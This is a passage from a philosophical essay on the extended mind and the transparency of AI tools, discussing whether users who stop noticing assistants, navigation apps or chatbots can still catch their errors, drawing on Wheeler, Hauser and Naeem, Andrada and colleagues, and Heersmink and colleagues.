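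Under this definition, users can still question the content a tool gives them. A shopper who expects a bill of about 40 pounds and gets 400 can object to the number without thinking about the device's buttons. She needs to examine the device only when she wants to know what went wrong.

Hauser and Naeem's main example is a cognitive scientist who is short of volunteers. She connects her own brain to a scanner and watches its changing states on a monitor. They argue in steps that she is still using her brain transparently:

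- Her way of using her brain did not change when she sat down and started to watch the monitor.
- If the monitor had shown another person's brain, she would clearly have been using her own transparently.
- Now suppose that it shows her own brain, and she wrongly thinks it is somebody else's. Her experience could be exactly the same as when she really is watching somebody else's.
- Transparency is a matter of experience, so if her use of her brain is transparent when she watches another person's, it can be transparent when she watches her own.

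If the scientist used the monitor to suppress her alpha waves, a rhythm in the brain's electrical activity, she would be using her brain opaquely, because she would be controlling it through what she saw of it. People can't suppress these waves just by deciding to, but they can learn to with neurofeedback. This opaque use seems to imply that her brain is no longer part of her mind, which is absurd. Hauser and Naeem reply that many processes run through one brain and that only this one is opaque. They conclude that philosophers should ask which *processes* are part of a person's thinking, rather than which objects are.

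They treat Tetris the same way. The player turns a shape to find out whether it fits, and separately steers it into the gap. Steering requires attention to the shape, but they suggest that testing the fit does not, because players seem unaware that they turn shapes for this purpose. They admit that only further research could provide evidence for this. This is the least convincing part of the reply, since a player who turns a shape to see whether it fits is presumably looking at it. If the same thing can count as attended to in one process and unattended in another at the same moment, it is also hard to say what observation would count against the requirement.

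Hauser and Naeem have a second reply, for people who think of extension in terms of standing beliefs like Otto's. Such beliefs depend on what a person is disposed to do, and a disposition can survive exceptions. Someone who occasionally takes the bus may still be disposed to cycle to work. On that view, a user who sometimes stops to look at her notebook can still have an extended mind, as long as she is generally disposed to use it transparently. This reply doesn't help much with Andrada's case, where the burden may be constant. But Hauser and Naeem could say of that case, as they do of the scientist's brain, that a woman who watches how she sits and walks still sees and reaches without thinking about her eyes and arms.

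### Checking part of one's own mind

According to Wheeler, if this requirement applies from moment to moment, a person's mind expands when she uses a tool without noticing it, and shrinks back to her skin when the tool breaks or she deliberately turns her attention to it. An assistant would therefore stop being part of a user's mind when she inspects it, and might become part of it again when she goes back to work.

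If the email writer spends a minute comparing the assistant's summary of a contract with the contract itself, it makes no practical difference to her whether the assistant was part of her mind during that minute. It matters more to a designer who wants the assistant to become part of her mind, because every check looks like a design failure. Wheeler himself comes to doubt that designers should always aim for transparency when the tool contains AI.

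If Facchin or Smart and colleagues are right, noticing a tool has no bearing on whether it is part of the mind. The assistant could show its suggestions in bright red and still count as part of the mind. But Smart and colleagues see a problem with *doubting* a tool. If Otto reads in his notebook that the museum is on 53rd Street, decides that this can't be correct, and goes somewhere else, nothing he does supports the claim that he believed it was on 53rd Street. They think transparency seemed important partly because a user who doesn't notice the notebook is less likely to question what is written in it.

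Automatically accepting the information a tool provides is a greater obstacle to scrutiny than not noticing the tool. Either can happen without the other: someone can study every page of a notebook and believe all of it, or forget that she is reading from a screen and still doubt what she reads.

The endorsement condition can't be very strict, though, if tools are to be judged by the same standard as memory. Inga may occasionally doubt her memory and look at a map, but her memory is still part of her mind. Likewise, an assistant could still count as part of a user's mind if she checked it now and then. If she verified every claim before accepting it, she would be treating the assistant as an outside source, like a newspaper. Clark and Chalmers expected cases between these two, and accepted that some might have no definite answer.

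According to Hauser and Naeem, a person can use a tool transparently and inspect it at the same time. The writer can accept the grey text fluently while fully aware that a program produced it. If she rereads every date because she knows the program tends to get dates wrong, she is using her knowledge of the tool, so the rereading is probably an opaque process. It can happen alongside the transparent process of writing, which remains part of her extended thinking.

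This removes a conceptual obstacle to checking, but it doesn't show that people can check well while they work. Polanyi also made a practical claim, that attending to a tool spoils the performance, and Hauser and Naeem's examples don't test it. Their scientist watches her brain activity but doesn't try to find out whether her reasoning is sound.

Another of their examples shows how little an inspection may reveal. A blind person wearing the camera and touch display faces a mirror and perceives the device on her forehead. Because she is using the device to inspect itself, any distortion in what the camera records will also distort her impression of the camera. A user who asks an assistant whether its summary of a contract is accurate is in a similar position, and has to read the contract to check the answer.

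## The argument that smart tools should stay noticeable

Wheeler's doubts about designing AI tools to go unnoticed rest on an argument with four premises, which he sets out in *The reappearing tool*:

- Neural networks may sort the world into different categories from the ones their users would apply.
- People stop noticing a tool that they use smoothly, and this can happen with tools that contain neural networks.
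- A network's verdicts can then guide what a person does without her noticing that she would have judged differently.
- If the tool is part of her mind, its verdicts become her own unconscious beliefs.

### From altered pictures to unconscious beliefs

A neural network learns from examples, so its designers don't write the rules it uses to sort things. Wheeler cites a 2013 paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues as evidence that these rules can differ from people's. They took a network that had learned to recognize pictures of cars and altered some of the pictures so slightly that people could see no difference, but the network no longer classified them as cars. Researchers call such pictures adversarial examples. Designers can add them to the training material, but Wheeler says the problem tends to reappear elsewhere, like a lump flattened under a carpet.

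More recent research has found the same weakness in software that reads traffic signs. Naeem and Hauser (2024), in *Should We Discourage AI Extension?*, cite a 2023 survey of attacks on such software and note that tiny changes to a stop sign can make the software read it as a right-of-way sign. These cases show that a network can rely on features that people ignore. But they are weak evidence of how often networks and people disagree in ordinary use, because the examples were designed to fool the network. As Naeem and Hauser point out, a system that fails on adversarial examples may still be reliable on most other inputs.

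Wheeler's argument doesn't depend on adversarial examples, though. A user would also reject a wrong date from a language model if she examined it, and the other premises apply to that error too.

His second premise needs support because a tool that makes judgements might seem harder to overlook than a hammer. Wheeler considers a "cognitive assistant" patented by James Kozloski of IBM, which would monitor its owner, learn her routines and predict what information she needs. If she had to talk to it, as people talk to Siri or Alexa, she would probably notice it. But if glasses displayed the information in her field of view, she might act on it without noticing where it came from. By that reasoning, the grey text in an email program is riskier than a chat window.

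The evidence that people stop noticing such devices was thin. Wheeler cites North Sense, a small device attached to the chest with piercings that vibrates when the wearer faces magnetic north. Liviu Babitz, of the company that makes it, said that after several weeks he sometimes did not feel the vibrations. But he had a product to sell, and a vibration is much simpler than a judgement from an AI assistant.

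Wheeler accepts that users will notice some of a network's odd verdicts before any harm is done. He worries about subtle ones, such as a small change in how a person classifies other people, which might affect how she treats them long before she realises it.

The fourth premise makes this worse because the glasses' verdicts become the user's own beliefs. Twin Otto, whose notebook gave the wrong address for the museum, had a false belief of his own. Likewise, a user whose glasses misclassified strangers would have false beliefs about them. Wheeler thinks other people could presumably judge her for these beliefs, as they do for her other unconscious beliefs.

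That last step is open to doubt. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, hold that a tool's role in someone's thinking doesn't settle whether it is part of her as an agent. That also depends on whether she controls what she does or is, for example, being manipulated. On their view, a user might have a good excuse for acting on a classification she never noticed, even if it counted as part of her mind.

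### Music, not muzak

Wheeler looks for an alternative by starting from the opposite extreme, a building that people have to converse with. The architect Usman Haque wanted intelligent buildings and their occupants to build up a shared history of interaction, so that people could compare their own idea of a space with the machine's. His project *Evolving Sonic Environment* was a neural network that people could walk around in, with units spread through the space and linked by sound. The network adapted to how people moved and often developed categories that a human observer would not necessarily have used.

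People in such a building could hardly overlook the technology, and talking with it might show them where they disagreed. But Wheeler doubts that people normally want misunderstandings and arguments with their devices. He looks for a middle course, which he explains by comparing music with muzak.

Studies in the 1930s found that American workers' alertness rose and fell during the day, and the Muzak Corporation offered to even it out. It piped calm music into workplaces when workers were alert and slightly livelier music when they were sluggish, using recordings with the jumps in pitch and volume flattened. The company wanted people to hear this music but not listen to it. Ordinary music attracts attention even when nothing has gone wrong. Wheeler thinks smart tools should sometimes be like ordinary music, so that users notice them while continuing to use them skilfully.

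His practical models are road signs and the spoken directions of a map app. A driver hears "turn left" and keeps driving, but she can also question it because she heard it as an instruction. He doesn't want every device to work like this. Tools without AI carry less of this risk, and he allows that going unnoticed may still be a mark of good design for them.

Spoken directions give the driver a chance to think, but how much that helps depends on what else she knows. She can see that an instruction is wrong if it would take her past a no-entry sign, but she may never notice that she is going the long way round an unfamiliar city, even if she hears every word. Telakivi and colleagues describe a taxi driver who always has her navigation app on and doesn't question it while everything seems to be going well. She could barely find her way without the app, so she has little to check its directions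 against.

### The shopping trolley

In *Between Transparency and Intrusion in Smart Machines* (2021), Wheeler restates the argument without relying on the extended mind. He has to give up the claim about unconscious beliefs, but the practical worry remains, because a person who acts on a bad classification has been misled whether or not the tool was part of her mind.

He also answers the objection that a tool that makes sophisticated judgements is bound to attract attention. People are unaware of much of the sorting and inferring their own brains do, so sophistication alone doesn't make a process noticeable. He leaves open whether any smart technology is necessarily noticeable.

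Wheeler's new example is the iCart, a supermarket trolley with a display in its handle that sorted products into three health categories and changed what shoppers bought. He imagines a later version in which a neural network has learned the categories and shows them as colours. The network would sometimes classify a product differently from the shopper, and he thinks she would follow the colours without noticing.

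The later paper is more cautious about the remedy, because noticeable interfaces don't suit every task. Wheeler draws on Reicherts and Rogers's (2020) study of Tableau, a program that turns data into charts. Tableau will draw any chart that fits the data, so a newcomer may not know which one to choose. The researchers added a conversational helper, secretly operated by a person, which prompted users about their choice. They concluded that conversation helps with unfamiliar or open-ended problems, while an ordinary graphical interface suits people who know what they are looking for.

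Wheeler infers that, apart from the worry about odd classifications, a smooth interface remains the ideal for many familiar tasks. But users are also most likely to miss odd classifications in these tasks. He expects demands for more intrusive interfaces to have little effect while neural networks perform so well. He also doubts that an interface could always show a network's reasoning, since often nobody knows why a network classified something as it did.

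He therefore uses Heidegger's account of signs to develop the middle course further. For someone who knows the weather, a south wind is a sign of rain and prompts her to do something about it. Likewise, a sign to Edinburgh Castle shows a driver where the castle is and prompts her to turn. She can do so without interrupting her driving, but she can also notice if the sign conflicts with what she knows of the city.

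Wheeler finds a device with these features in a 2013 study by Kalnikaitė, Bird and Rogers. They clipped a small scanner and display to a shopping trolley. When a shopper scanned a product, the number of lights showed how far the food had travelled and their colour showed whether it was organic. A happy, neutral or unhappy face showed how her choices compared with other people's. Shoppers said the device didn't disturb their shopping, although it slowed them down. They checked more alternative products when the face was neutral or unhappy than when it was happy.

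Wheeler takes the fact that shoppers slowed down as evidence that they could assess the device critically. The study suggests that people can notice a device without finding it disruptive. But the shoppers were using the device's figures to compare groceries, and Wheeler's account of the study doesn't show that they questioned those figures or would have caught a wrong one. If the device had wrongly shown a happy face, they would presumably have checked fewer alternatives.

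### The bent nail

In the third premise, Wheeler assumes that a person who doesn't notice a tool is likely to miss its errors. But a carpenter absorbed in his work, who doesn't notice his hammer, still sees a bent nail because it is in front of him and he knows what a straight one looks like. He may even see it sooner, because he is watching the nail rather than the hammer.

Some AI errors are easy to notice. Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019), in *AI Extenders*, describe a person who translates with software and knows a little of both languages. She leaves the easy sentences to the program, translates those she thinks are too difficult for it herself, and corrects translations that make no sense. They expect the result to be much better than she or the program could produce alone. She can spot a nonsensical sentence by reading the translation, but if the program drops the word "not" and the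 sentence is still fluent, she may not notice until she compares it with the original.

The shopper with the imagined iCart is worse off. If the handle shows a green light for a sugary cereal bar, she can't see the sugar by looking at the wrapper and would have to read the label. If she knew nothing about the bar, she would miss the error even after studying the light for a minute, though Wheeler says she wouldn't notice it because the colours fit so smoothly into her shopping.

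Sometimes the user can't see the result she would need to check. Suppose the email writer's assistant also moves unimportant messages to a folder she rarely opens, and it puts a message from her landlord there. She won't find that message by reading her inbox, however carefully she reads.

The wrong date in her email falls between these cases. If she knows the meeting is on Thursday and reads "Tuesday" in the grey text, she has a good chance of noticing. If the date comes from an old message she has forgotten, she has nothing to compare it with. She may also accept the sentence without reading it, like a carpenter who has stopped looking at the nail as well as the hammer. How often people do this is a question for the experiments on over-reliance, not for arguments about what transparency means.

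So whether people notice a tool doesn't by itself determine whether they see its errors, but noticing it can give them a reason to look for errors that don't show. A writer who remembers that a program supplied the date, and knows that such programs get dates wrong, has a reason to open her calendar. If she has forgotten the program, nothing in the sentence itself would give her a reason to check. This supports a narrower version of Wheeler's premise, that an unnoticed tool is most dangerous when its errors look like correct results and the user could have checked them if she had thought of it.

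### Clark on checks without awareness

Clark, who thinks that much checking is unconscious, has a reason to reject even this narrower version.

He adapts an example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard. A man called Temp checks the temperature of a room on a broken thermometer. His beliefs are still correct, because a hidden helper keeps adjusting the room to match the reading. Pritchard says Temp doesn't *know* the temperature, since his success is due to the helper and not to any ability of his own.

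Clark supposes that the helper takes every Wednesday off. In one version, Temp notices that projects relying on the thermometer tend to fail on Wednesdays, and he stops trusting it on those days. Clark then imagines Temp2, who never notices the pattern. Her brain comes to associate the word "Wednesday" on her computer screen with bad readings, and on Wednesdays she doesn't attend to what the thermometer shows. If the helper began to take Tuesdays off instead, her brain would slowly adjust. Clark thinks Temp2 is taking genuine care over her beliefs, though she never thinks about the thermometer's reliability. He says Otto's brain can assess his notebook in the same way, which would let the notebook be both part of his mind and a source of knowledge.

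If Clark is right, a tool can guide someone without her awareness and still be checked. But Temp2's brain can learn only because the thermometer's errors have a pattern and lead to something she can register, such as a failed project. The shopper who buys the cereal bar enjoys it, so her brain receives no sign that the green light was wrong. Rare or seemingly random errors would also be hard to learn from.

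Unconscious learning can also do harm. Clark supports his story with research on implicit bias, which he says shows that people learn associations without being aware of it. Wheeler fears that a network will subtly change how its users classify other people. A brain that can unconsciously learn to distrust a thermometer could presumably learn a prejudice from a pair of glasses in the same way.

Clark thinks conscious checks are still useful even though people also check unconsciously. A person who sees a calculator show a number far from her estimate can ask whether the device is faulty or she pressed the wrong key. She can also learn methods for testing her sources and teach them to others. Devices can help people stay alert, too. Clark describes airport scanners that occasionally project a false image of a suspicious object, because the operators' attention drifts during a boring task.

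He leaves designers to work out how people can be careful about new tools while also absorbing them fluently. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he still says that it is basic human nature to build thinking systems that fluidly incorporate non-biological resources, and that recognising this should change how people think about the threats of AI as well as its promises.

### Naeem and Hauser on responsible use

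Naeem and Hauser, who elsewhere defend the view that a tool must go unnoticed to extend the mind, reply to Wheeler. They accept that neural networks make strange errors, but argue that people can use AI without noticing it and still be responsible about what they believe.

Naeem and Hauser imagine EarSpeak, an earpiece that names the objects in front of its wearer. Saira, who is blind, has used it for a year. She is no longer aware of the voice and would simply say that there is a door ahead. Naeem and Hauser admit that nobody knows whether people can understand speech without attending to its source, and suggest that a device using touch would support their argument equally well. But if Saira's experience is possible, it is a problem for Wheeler, because users might also stop noticing his spoken map directions with practice.

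Their first reply is that people tend not to use unreliable tools transparently. In one example, Amna has an early EarSpeak that fails to mention doors, so its users keep walking into them. She has to stay constantly alert to her surroundings, so she sends it back. In another version, she can't return it, and learns to trust the device when it speaks but conclude nothing from its silence. Eventually she does this without effort, and her way of using the device is reliable even though the device itself is still faulty.

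This reply works for errors that hurt users, who discover the doors EarSpeak misses by walking into them. Someone whose assistant misstates a clause in a contract gets no comparable warning, at least until there is a dispute. Naeem and Hauser recognise the problem. If EarSpeak missed only one table in a hundred, or called tables desks, its users might find no pattern to learn and could go on trusting it.

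Their second reply is that AI tools can also break down in noticeable ways. Saira knows there is a table in her kitchen, so if EarSpeak doesn't mention it, she may realise that something is wrong with the device. In the same way, somebody who glimpses a lion in a dark city street will doubt her eyes, because she knows lions don't live there.

Naeem and Hauser explain what this requires with an idea from virtue reliabilism, the theory that knowledge comes from a person's own reliable abilities. A way of forming beliefs is *cognitively integrated* when the person could notice if it stopped being reliable. They prefer the term *epistemic integration*, to distinguish this from a tool merely becoming part of someone's mind. Wheeler's worry, in these terms, is that a tool could become part of a person's mind without her being able to tell when it misleads her.

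They describe two ways to achieve epistemic integration. One is to learn what makes the tool reliable. Saira could study EarSpeak's code and training data and read about its faults, so that she can recognise the signs of failure. This is harder with neural networks, which even their developers may not fully understand. The other is to use the tool for a long time and form many beliefs with it. Those beliefs become connected with the rest of what she knows, so a bad one is likely to conflict with another belief and alert her. This takes longer, and until then she may have little defence against errors.

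Both methods depend on the user already holding beliefs that count against a false one. A cardiologist whose surgical AI suggests cutting an important vein will suspect a fault, because years of training have taught her to handle that vein with great care. Faiza, who knows little about the deep sea, asks a chatbot how creatures there get their energy. If it says they get it directly from the sun, she can reject the answer, because she knows the deep sea is dark. If it says they eat certain rocks, she may well believe it, because she knows nothing that would rule it out.

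Other evidence counts against the source and not against a particular claim, as when a calculator's display flickers. Naeem and Hauser want designers to supply more evidence of this kind, and they make several recommendations:

- Developers should make systems reliable, and a system could report how confident it is in each result.
- Systems for expert work should go to experts, and societies should keep training those experts.
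- A failing system should fail conspicuously. EarSpeak might do better to shut down at the first sign of trouble than to keep offering its best guess.
- People should learn how AI works and fails, and companies should disclose their trained models, algorithms, data and training methods.

The advice to make failures conspicuous doesn't cover a wrong date, which a language model can produce while running normally. People often consult general assistants because they don't know the answer, so reserving expert systems for experts doesn't help much there either.

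Naeem and Hauser discuss the altered road signs for the same reason. A driver who is told that a panda is crossing a city street will probably be suspicious. But stop signs and right-of-way signs are equally likely at a junction, so she has no reason to doubt a system that confuses them. They reply that a reliable way of forming beliefs can occasionally produce a false one, and that the law should protect road signs from tampering, as it already does for the sake of human drivers. This is a fair answer to sabotage, but such a law wouldn't prevent the errors the system makes without any tampering.

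They make an exception for AI systems prone to enough subtle errors, which they say should be noticeable during use. This brings them close to Wheeler, and their remaining disagreement with him is mostly about how many systems the exception covers. Users can't tell from experience whether a system is one of these, because subtle errors are the ones they miss. Somebody has to compare the system's results with answers obtained another way and tell users where it tends to go wrong.

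## Seeing through a system and seeing into it

Comparing a system's results with answers from elsewhere shows how often it is wrong, but not why. People who call for more transparent AI usually want to know why as well, so they want to see *into* the system. A tool is transparent in use, by contrast, when the user sees *through* it to her task. Because "transparent" has both meanings, a company could honestly call its assistant transparent while a regulator complained that it wasn't.

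### Knowing the steps behind a result

Philosophers of science took up the problem of hidden workings when they studied computer simulations. A climate simulation might predict that the sea will rise by 0.44 metres over some period, after more arithmetic than any scientist could follow. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, gave the definition of epistemic opacity that later writers usually start from. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she doesn't then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the steps that bear on whether to believe the result. It is *essentially* opaque to her if her nature prevents her from ever knowing them all. A page of algebra may be opaque to a student on Monday and clear by Friday, but no amount of study would get her through every step of the climate simulation.

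Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that this leaves open what counts as a relevant step. If a step is large, such as working out the state of the climate on one date, scientists can look at each result, and the simulation hardly seems opaque. If a step is a single addition, it is doubtful that each one matters, since scientists also rely on instruments without knowing much about how they work. He discusses a repair by Durán and Formanek, under which a simulation is opaque if nobody can check by hand that the computer has solved its equations correctly. Beisbart prefers to call a method opaque to the degree that people find it hard to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

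His version suits language models better. Suppose someone with unlimited patience repeated every multiplication that led a model to write "Tuesday" in the writer's email. She would confirm that the program had run properly, but she wouldn't know why it wrote "Tuesday", or whether the meeting was on Tuesday. Unlike a simulation, which solves its equations correctly if its arithmetic is correct, a language model can do all its arithmetic correctly and still produce a false sentence.

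Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some of the opacity of machine learning doesn't come from the limitations of the people trying to understand it. If so, training them better won't remove that opacity.

However, opacity alone is not a reason to distrust something. A post on the blog Crooked Timber (2026) points out that people recognised opaque processes long before AI, and once used the word "sympathy" for mechanisms whose beginning and end they could see but whose middle they couldn't. People can't see much of what goes on in their own brains either, yet they have good reason to trust their memory for most purposes.

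### Operating a tool and understanding its output

Transparency-in-use also comes in different kinds. In *Varieties of Transparency*, Andrada, Clowes and Smart adopt Richard Heersmink's 2013 distinction between procedural and representational transparency. Procedural transparency is the ease with which a practised user operates a tool. Representational transparency, which Heersmink later called informational transparency, is the ease with which she understands what its output means. A tourist may swipe quickly through a weather app but not understand its pressure chart, while a sailor may understand the chart at a glance but be unable to find the button that opens it. A hammer has only procedural transparency, because it gives its user nothing to interpret.

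A user can understand an output without knowing whether it is true. Heersmink and colleagues give the example of the sentence "the lecture starts at 9 AM", which a fluent reader of English understands without thinking about the words. She would understand it just as easily if it were false and the lecture started at ten.

### What there is to see into

For seeing into a system, Andrada and colleagues use the term reflective transparency. They distinguish three kinds, according to what people want to see:

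- Information transparency concerns facts about the system that help people judge whether it is fair, safe or reliable, such as its algorithms and training data. Different people need different facts. A woman whose bank refuses her a loan may want to know which data counted against her, while a regulator may want to know how the system treats applicants in general.
- Material transparency concerns what it takes to build and run the system, including energy, mining and labour. Andrada and colleagues cite a 2019 report that training some AI systems could emit as much carbon as five cars in their lifetimes, a figure that predates today's models.
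- Transformational transparency concerns what the system does to the people who use it. Someone who always navigates by satellite may find her way differently after a few years, for better or worse, without knowing that she has changed. She may find out only when her phone runs out of power.

Not all of these kinds of openness help a user decide whether to believe an output. Learning how much electricity her assistant uses would not help the email writer judge the date in the grey text. If she learned that the model's training data ended in January, she would have a reason to be careful about later events in general. Transformational transparency might help her indirectly, by showing her that she no longer reads contracts closely enough to notice a bad summary.

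A company could publish its code, training data and electricity bill, and the system could still be epistemically opaque. Andrada and colleagues add that transparency in practice is what matters. They accept that AI systems may be fully explicable in principle, perhaps to a mind superior to ours, but in practice a company may not disclose its carbon footprint, and perhaps nobody can interpret the numbers inside a neural network.

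### Four combinations

Transparency-in-use and openness to understanding can each occur without the other, which Wheeler calls a "double dissociation".

Andrada and colleagues turn this into a grid with four positions, though they think of both properties as matters of degree:

- Facebook's EdgeRank, an algorithm that selected the posts people saw, was easy to see through and hard to see into. People could keep up with friends without noticing it, but they couldn't see how it made its choices and could adjust very little.
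- Some industrial decision-support systems are probably the reverse. An engineer might be able to inspect the basis of every recommendation, but only by working through several screens each time.
- A navigation app can offer a good deal of both if it offers them at different times.
- An office expenses system that keeps rejecting a claim with an unexplained error code offers neither. Andrada and colleagues expect systems of this sort to be especially hard to understand or control when they misbehave.

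They doubt that a technology can be highly transparent in both ways at once. A hammer looks like a counterexample, since a carpenter understands it well and doesn't think about it while hammering. Their claim is more plausible for systems that nobody can understand without stopping to study them, which include most AI.

### The map app, on the road and at home

Their main example is Google Maps. A driver often knows where she wants to go but not how to get there, and the app lets her drive there anyway, provided she has learned to follow it. It has to stay out of the way while she drives, because obtrusive alerts about every change of route or road conditions could be dangerous. When she plans the journey at home, she may want to know why the algorithm chose one road over another, change how it chooses, or find out how well it performs. An app could let her do all this before she sets off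 and become unobtrusive again once she is driving.

This resembles Polanyi's suggestion that people can alternate between relying on a thing and examining it. Alternating works well for standing preferences, such as avoiding motorways. It works less well for a mistake that first appears on the road, such as a diversion down a lane that closed that morning, because the driver couldn't have found it by checking at home. The email writer's wrong date also appears mid-task, but unlike the driver, she can safely stop and look.

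Andrada and colleagues connect the example to the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between two forms of agency. *Basic* agency is the capacity to act. *Strong* agency is the capacity to reflect on what one is doing, evaluate and regulate oneself, and organise projects over time. Transparency-in-use supports basic agency, because a writer who struggles with an unfamiliar word processor may lose her thought before she finishes the sentence. Reflective transparency supports strong agency, because someone who knows how a system works and how it affects her can change how she uses it or stop using it.

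Each kind of transparency can also interfere with the form of agency that the other supports. Explaining the routing algorithm doesn't help a driver in the middle of a roundabout, and if the app always runs smoothly, she may never have reason to ask whether she wants to depend on it. Andrada and colleagues conclude that the AI systems people use pervasively should offer some of both kinds of transparency. They don't say how much of each, and they warn that the two forms of agency may be harder to separate in practice than in their scheme.

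Seeing through a system and seeing into it are hard to separate when a user checks a single output. When someone writing an email with an assistant opens her calendar to check a date, she has stopped writing fluently, but she isn't reconsidering her relationship with the assistant. She is probably checking because she learned, while reflecting earlier, that such programs get dates wrong. A view into a system will help her in her daily work only if she learns something from it that she can remember and use when she is busy.

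### Easy to use, easy to read, hard to explain

Heersmink and colleagues applied these distinctions to the 2023 versions of ChatGPT and Bard, the Google chatbot later renamed Gemini. Both had a plain interface that users soon stopped noticing, and both wrote prose that was easy to understand. But users didn't know exactly what text the models had learned from or why a question produced one answer rather than another. The chatbots therefore lacked what Heersmink and colleagues call data transparency and algorithmic transparency.

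They asked the two chatbots where their information came from. Both correctly named Marie Curie as the first woman to win a Nobel Prize, but only Bard pointed to a source, a Wikipedia list. Both wrote decent summaries of Clark's *Natural-Born Cyborgs*. Bard's reply indicated that it had also drawn on online articles and essays about the book, but when they asked which ones, it answered that it could not help with that.

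The version of ChatGPT used in these exchanges couldn't search the web, but many assistants now do and link to the pages they find. A link helps a reader check a claim, but it doesn't show how the model came to write it. Some models also display a written account of their reasoning, which a user can check for mistakes. But this account is also generated text, sometimes only a summary, and it may leave out things that affected the answer.

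People often trust experts whose reasoning they can't follow, so hidden workings need not leave a user helpless. Heersmink and colleagues take from the philosopher Alvin Goldman a list of things a layperson can consider:

- how good the expert's arguments are
- whether other experts agree with them
- how other experts rate this one
- the expert's track record
- the expert's interests and biases

They think these tests are harder to apply to a chatbot. By 2023 ChatGPT had passed legal and medical exams, which is a good track record. But a model may be less reliable on subjects that its training data hardly covered, and a user who doesn't know what was in the data can't tell which other subjects the record applies to.

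Asking an expert doesn't fully solve the problem either. Some people understand how a thermometer works and can vouch for its readings, but Heersmink and colleagues say that nobody can vouch in this general way for a large language model's answers. A historian can judge a particular answer about history, and an AI researcher can say when mistakes are likely. Both are useful, but a user in a hurry has neither available to ask.

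### Errors that cause no breakdown

The central difference between a hammer and a chatbot is where the user can check the result. A carpenter can see that a nail is bent, but the facts that make a chatbot's claim true or false are usually somewhere else, in a calendar, an archive or another country. A chatbot can therefore be transparent in both the procedural and representational senses and still leave its user with a mistaken belief.

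Smooth use is also weaker evidence that a tool is doing what its user intends. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, describe a smart tennis racket that adjusts the player's movements to improve her game. She feels an uninterrupted flow, as she might with an ordinary racket, which feels that way because it responds only to her. But the smart racket anticipates her and intervenes in ways she isn't fully aware of, so she can no longer tell from the feeling who is responsible for the stroke.

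Heersmink and colleagues accept that conversations with chatbots can break down. When a chatbot gives an obviously false or strange answer, the user may stop, wonder why, and begin to doubt its other answers. But whether the problem is obvious depends on what the user knows, as with ChatGPT's date for the Mona Lisa.

Their test of references shows how plausible a mistake can look. They asked each chatbot for a short essay defending the extended mind, with references. ChatGPT cited a 2018 article on cognitive scaffolding by B. Hutchinson, and Bard cited a 2012 book by J. Sutton and P. Levy, but neither publication exists. John Sutton is a prominent extended-mind theorist and Neil Levy has also written on the subject, so Bard seems to have combined the surnames of real authors. Heersmink knows this literature and could see the problem fairly easily, but a student new to the topic would have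 had little reason to suspect it.

The people most likely to notice breakdowns of this kind are therefore those who least need the warning. Other users can still detect the errors by comparing an answer with other sources, as Heersmink and colleagues point out, so their earlier claim that such errors are "impossible to detect" for someone who isn't already knowledgeable is too strong. A student who types the title of the invented book into a library catalogue will find out that it doesn't exist, however little she knows about the subject. But nothing interrupts her to prompt that search. Heidegger's worker inspects his hammer after finding it damaged, while the student has to check the reference before she has any sign that something is wrong.

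### A partner in conversation

One can reasonably doubt whether a chatbot can be transparent at all. The philosopher of technology Don Ihde argued in 1990 that people sometimes relate to a device as a "quasi-other", something more than an object and less than an animal or a person. Heersmink and colleagues think that chatbots invite this kind of relationship. ChatGPT's words appeared one after another, as if somebody were typing, users could take Bard's pause before answering for thought, and both programs called themselves "I". A user who feels that she is talking to someone is still noticing the chatbot, so Wheeler thinks it plausible to class a conversational interface as intrusive.

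Heersmink and colleagues nevertheless describe chatbots as both quasi-others and transparent in use. A phone call suggests how they could be both. The caller stops noticing the phone but not her friend, and she attends to what her friend is saying rather than to the sound of the voice. Likewise, a person chatting with an assistant may stop noticing the text box and buttons while still attending to the apparent partner.

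But noticing a partner is different from noticing a program that makes mistakes. Some philosophers hold that a listener may accept what a speaker tells her unless she has a reason to doubt it. Tyler Burge argues for this on the grounds that intelligible speech indicates a rational source, and rational sources tend towards the truth. A chatbot's prose is intelligible whether or not it is correct, and Heersmink and colleagues deny that it comes from a rational source. If they are right, a user who treats an answer as somebody's word may be less inclined to check it than one who remembers that it is a program's output. So attracting attention is not much protection, because users may notice the chatbot as a partner rather than a program.

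Noller (2025), in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, rejects the choice between seeing a language model as an instrument and seeing it as a quasi-other. He calls the connection between people and language models an "extension relation", in which the model helps to constitute a person's thinking and action instead of standing opposite her. He also takes seriously the objection that philosophers of this school describe people's relations with technology as too harmonious and overlook distraction and the loss of skills. But his proposal concerns the nature of the relation and leaves open what a user notices. Two people might both think with a model, one feeling that she was talking to somebody and the other that she was alone with her draft.

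### What exactly goes unnoticed

When people say that an assistant goes unnoticed, they could mean that its user stops noticing the interface, doesn't notice that a contribution came from AI, or doesn't notice that she needs to judge the contribution. One of these can happen without another. A student who asks a chatbot for a date knows that a program supplied it, but may not consider whether it could be wrong. A newspaper's fact-checker may check every date in a paragraph without knowing that a program wrote it.

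The form of the assistant affects which of these is likely. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo compare forms by the size of the pieces that the person and the system exchange. In a chat, these are whole answers or paragraphs, as in a conversation between two people. A program that completes sentences supplies words while the person is writing. They compare this to a person at a conference who is looking for a word to describe the prose of the philosopher Gilles Deleuze. A colleague offers "abstruse", and she finishes her sentence with it. The word expresses an opinion she already held, so she makes it her own.

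Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo call this "midtended" cognition because it lies between what a person intends and what outside things contribute. The system's contribution becomes part of her intentional work, and she keeps some sense of being its author. She may accept a suggestion because it is what she was about to write. But they also list trust, laziness, and fear that her own standards are lower than the system's as reasons, and none of these makes the suggestion correct. At the conference, she can thank her colleague and everyone present knows where the word came from, but the person who receives the writer's email can't tell which words were hers.

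The table compares four forms of assistant and lists what each makes easy to overlook. Only experiments can establish how often people overlook these things.

| Form | The interface | That AI contributed | The need to judge the contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | The text box and buttons soon go unnoticed, though the apparent partner may not | Obvious during the chat, but easy to forget once the user has pasted the answer elsewhere | Easy to overlook when the answer is clear and confident |
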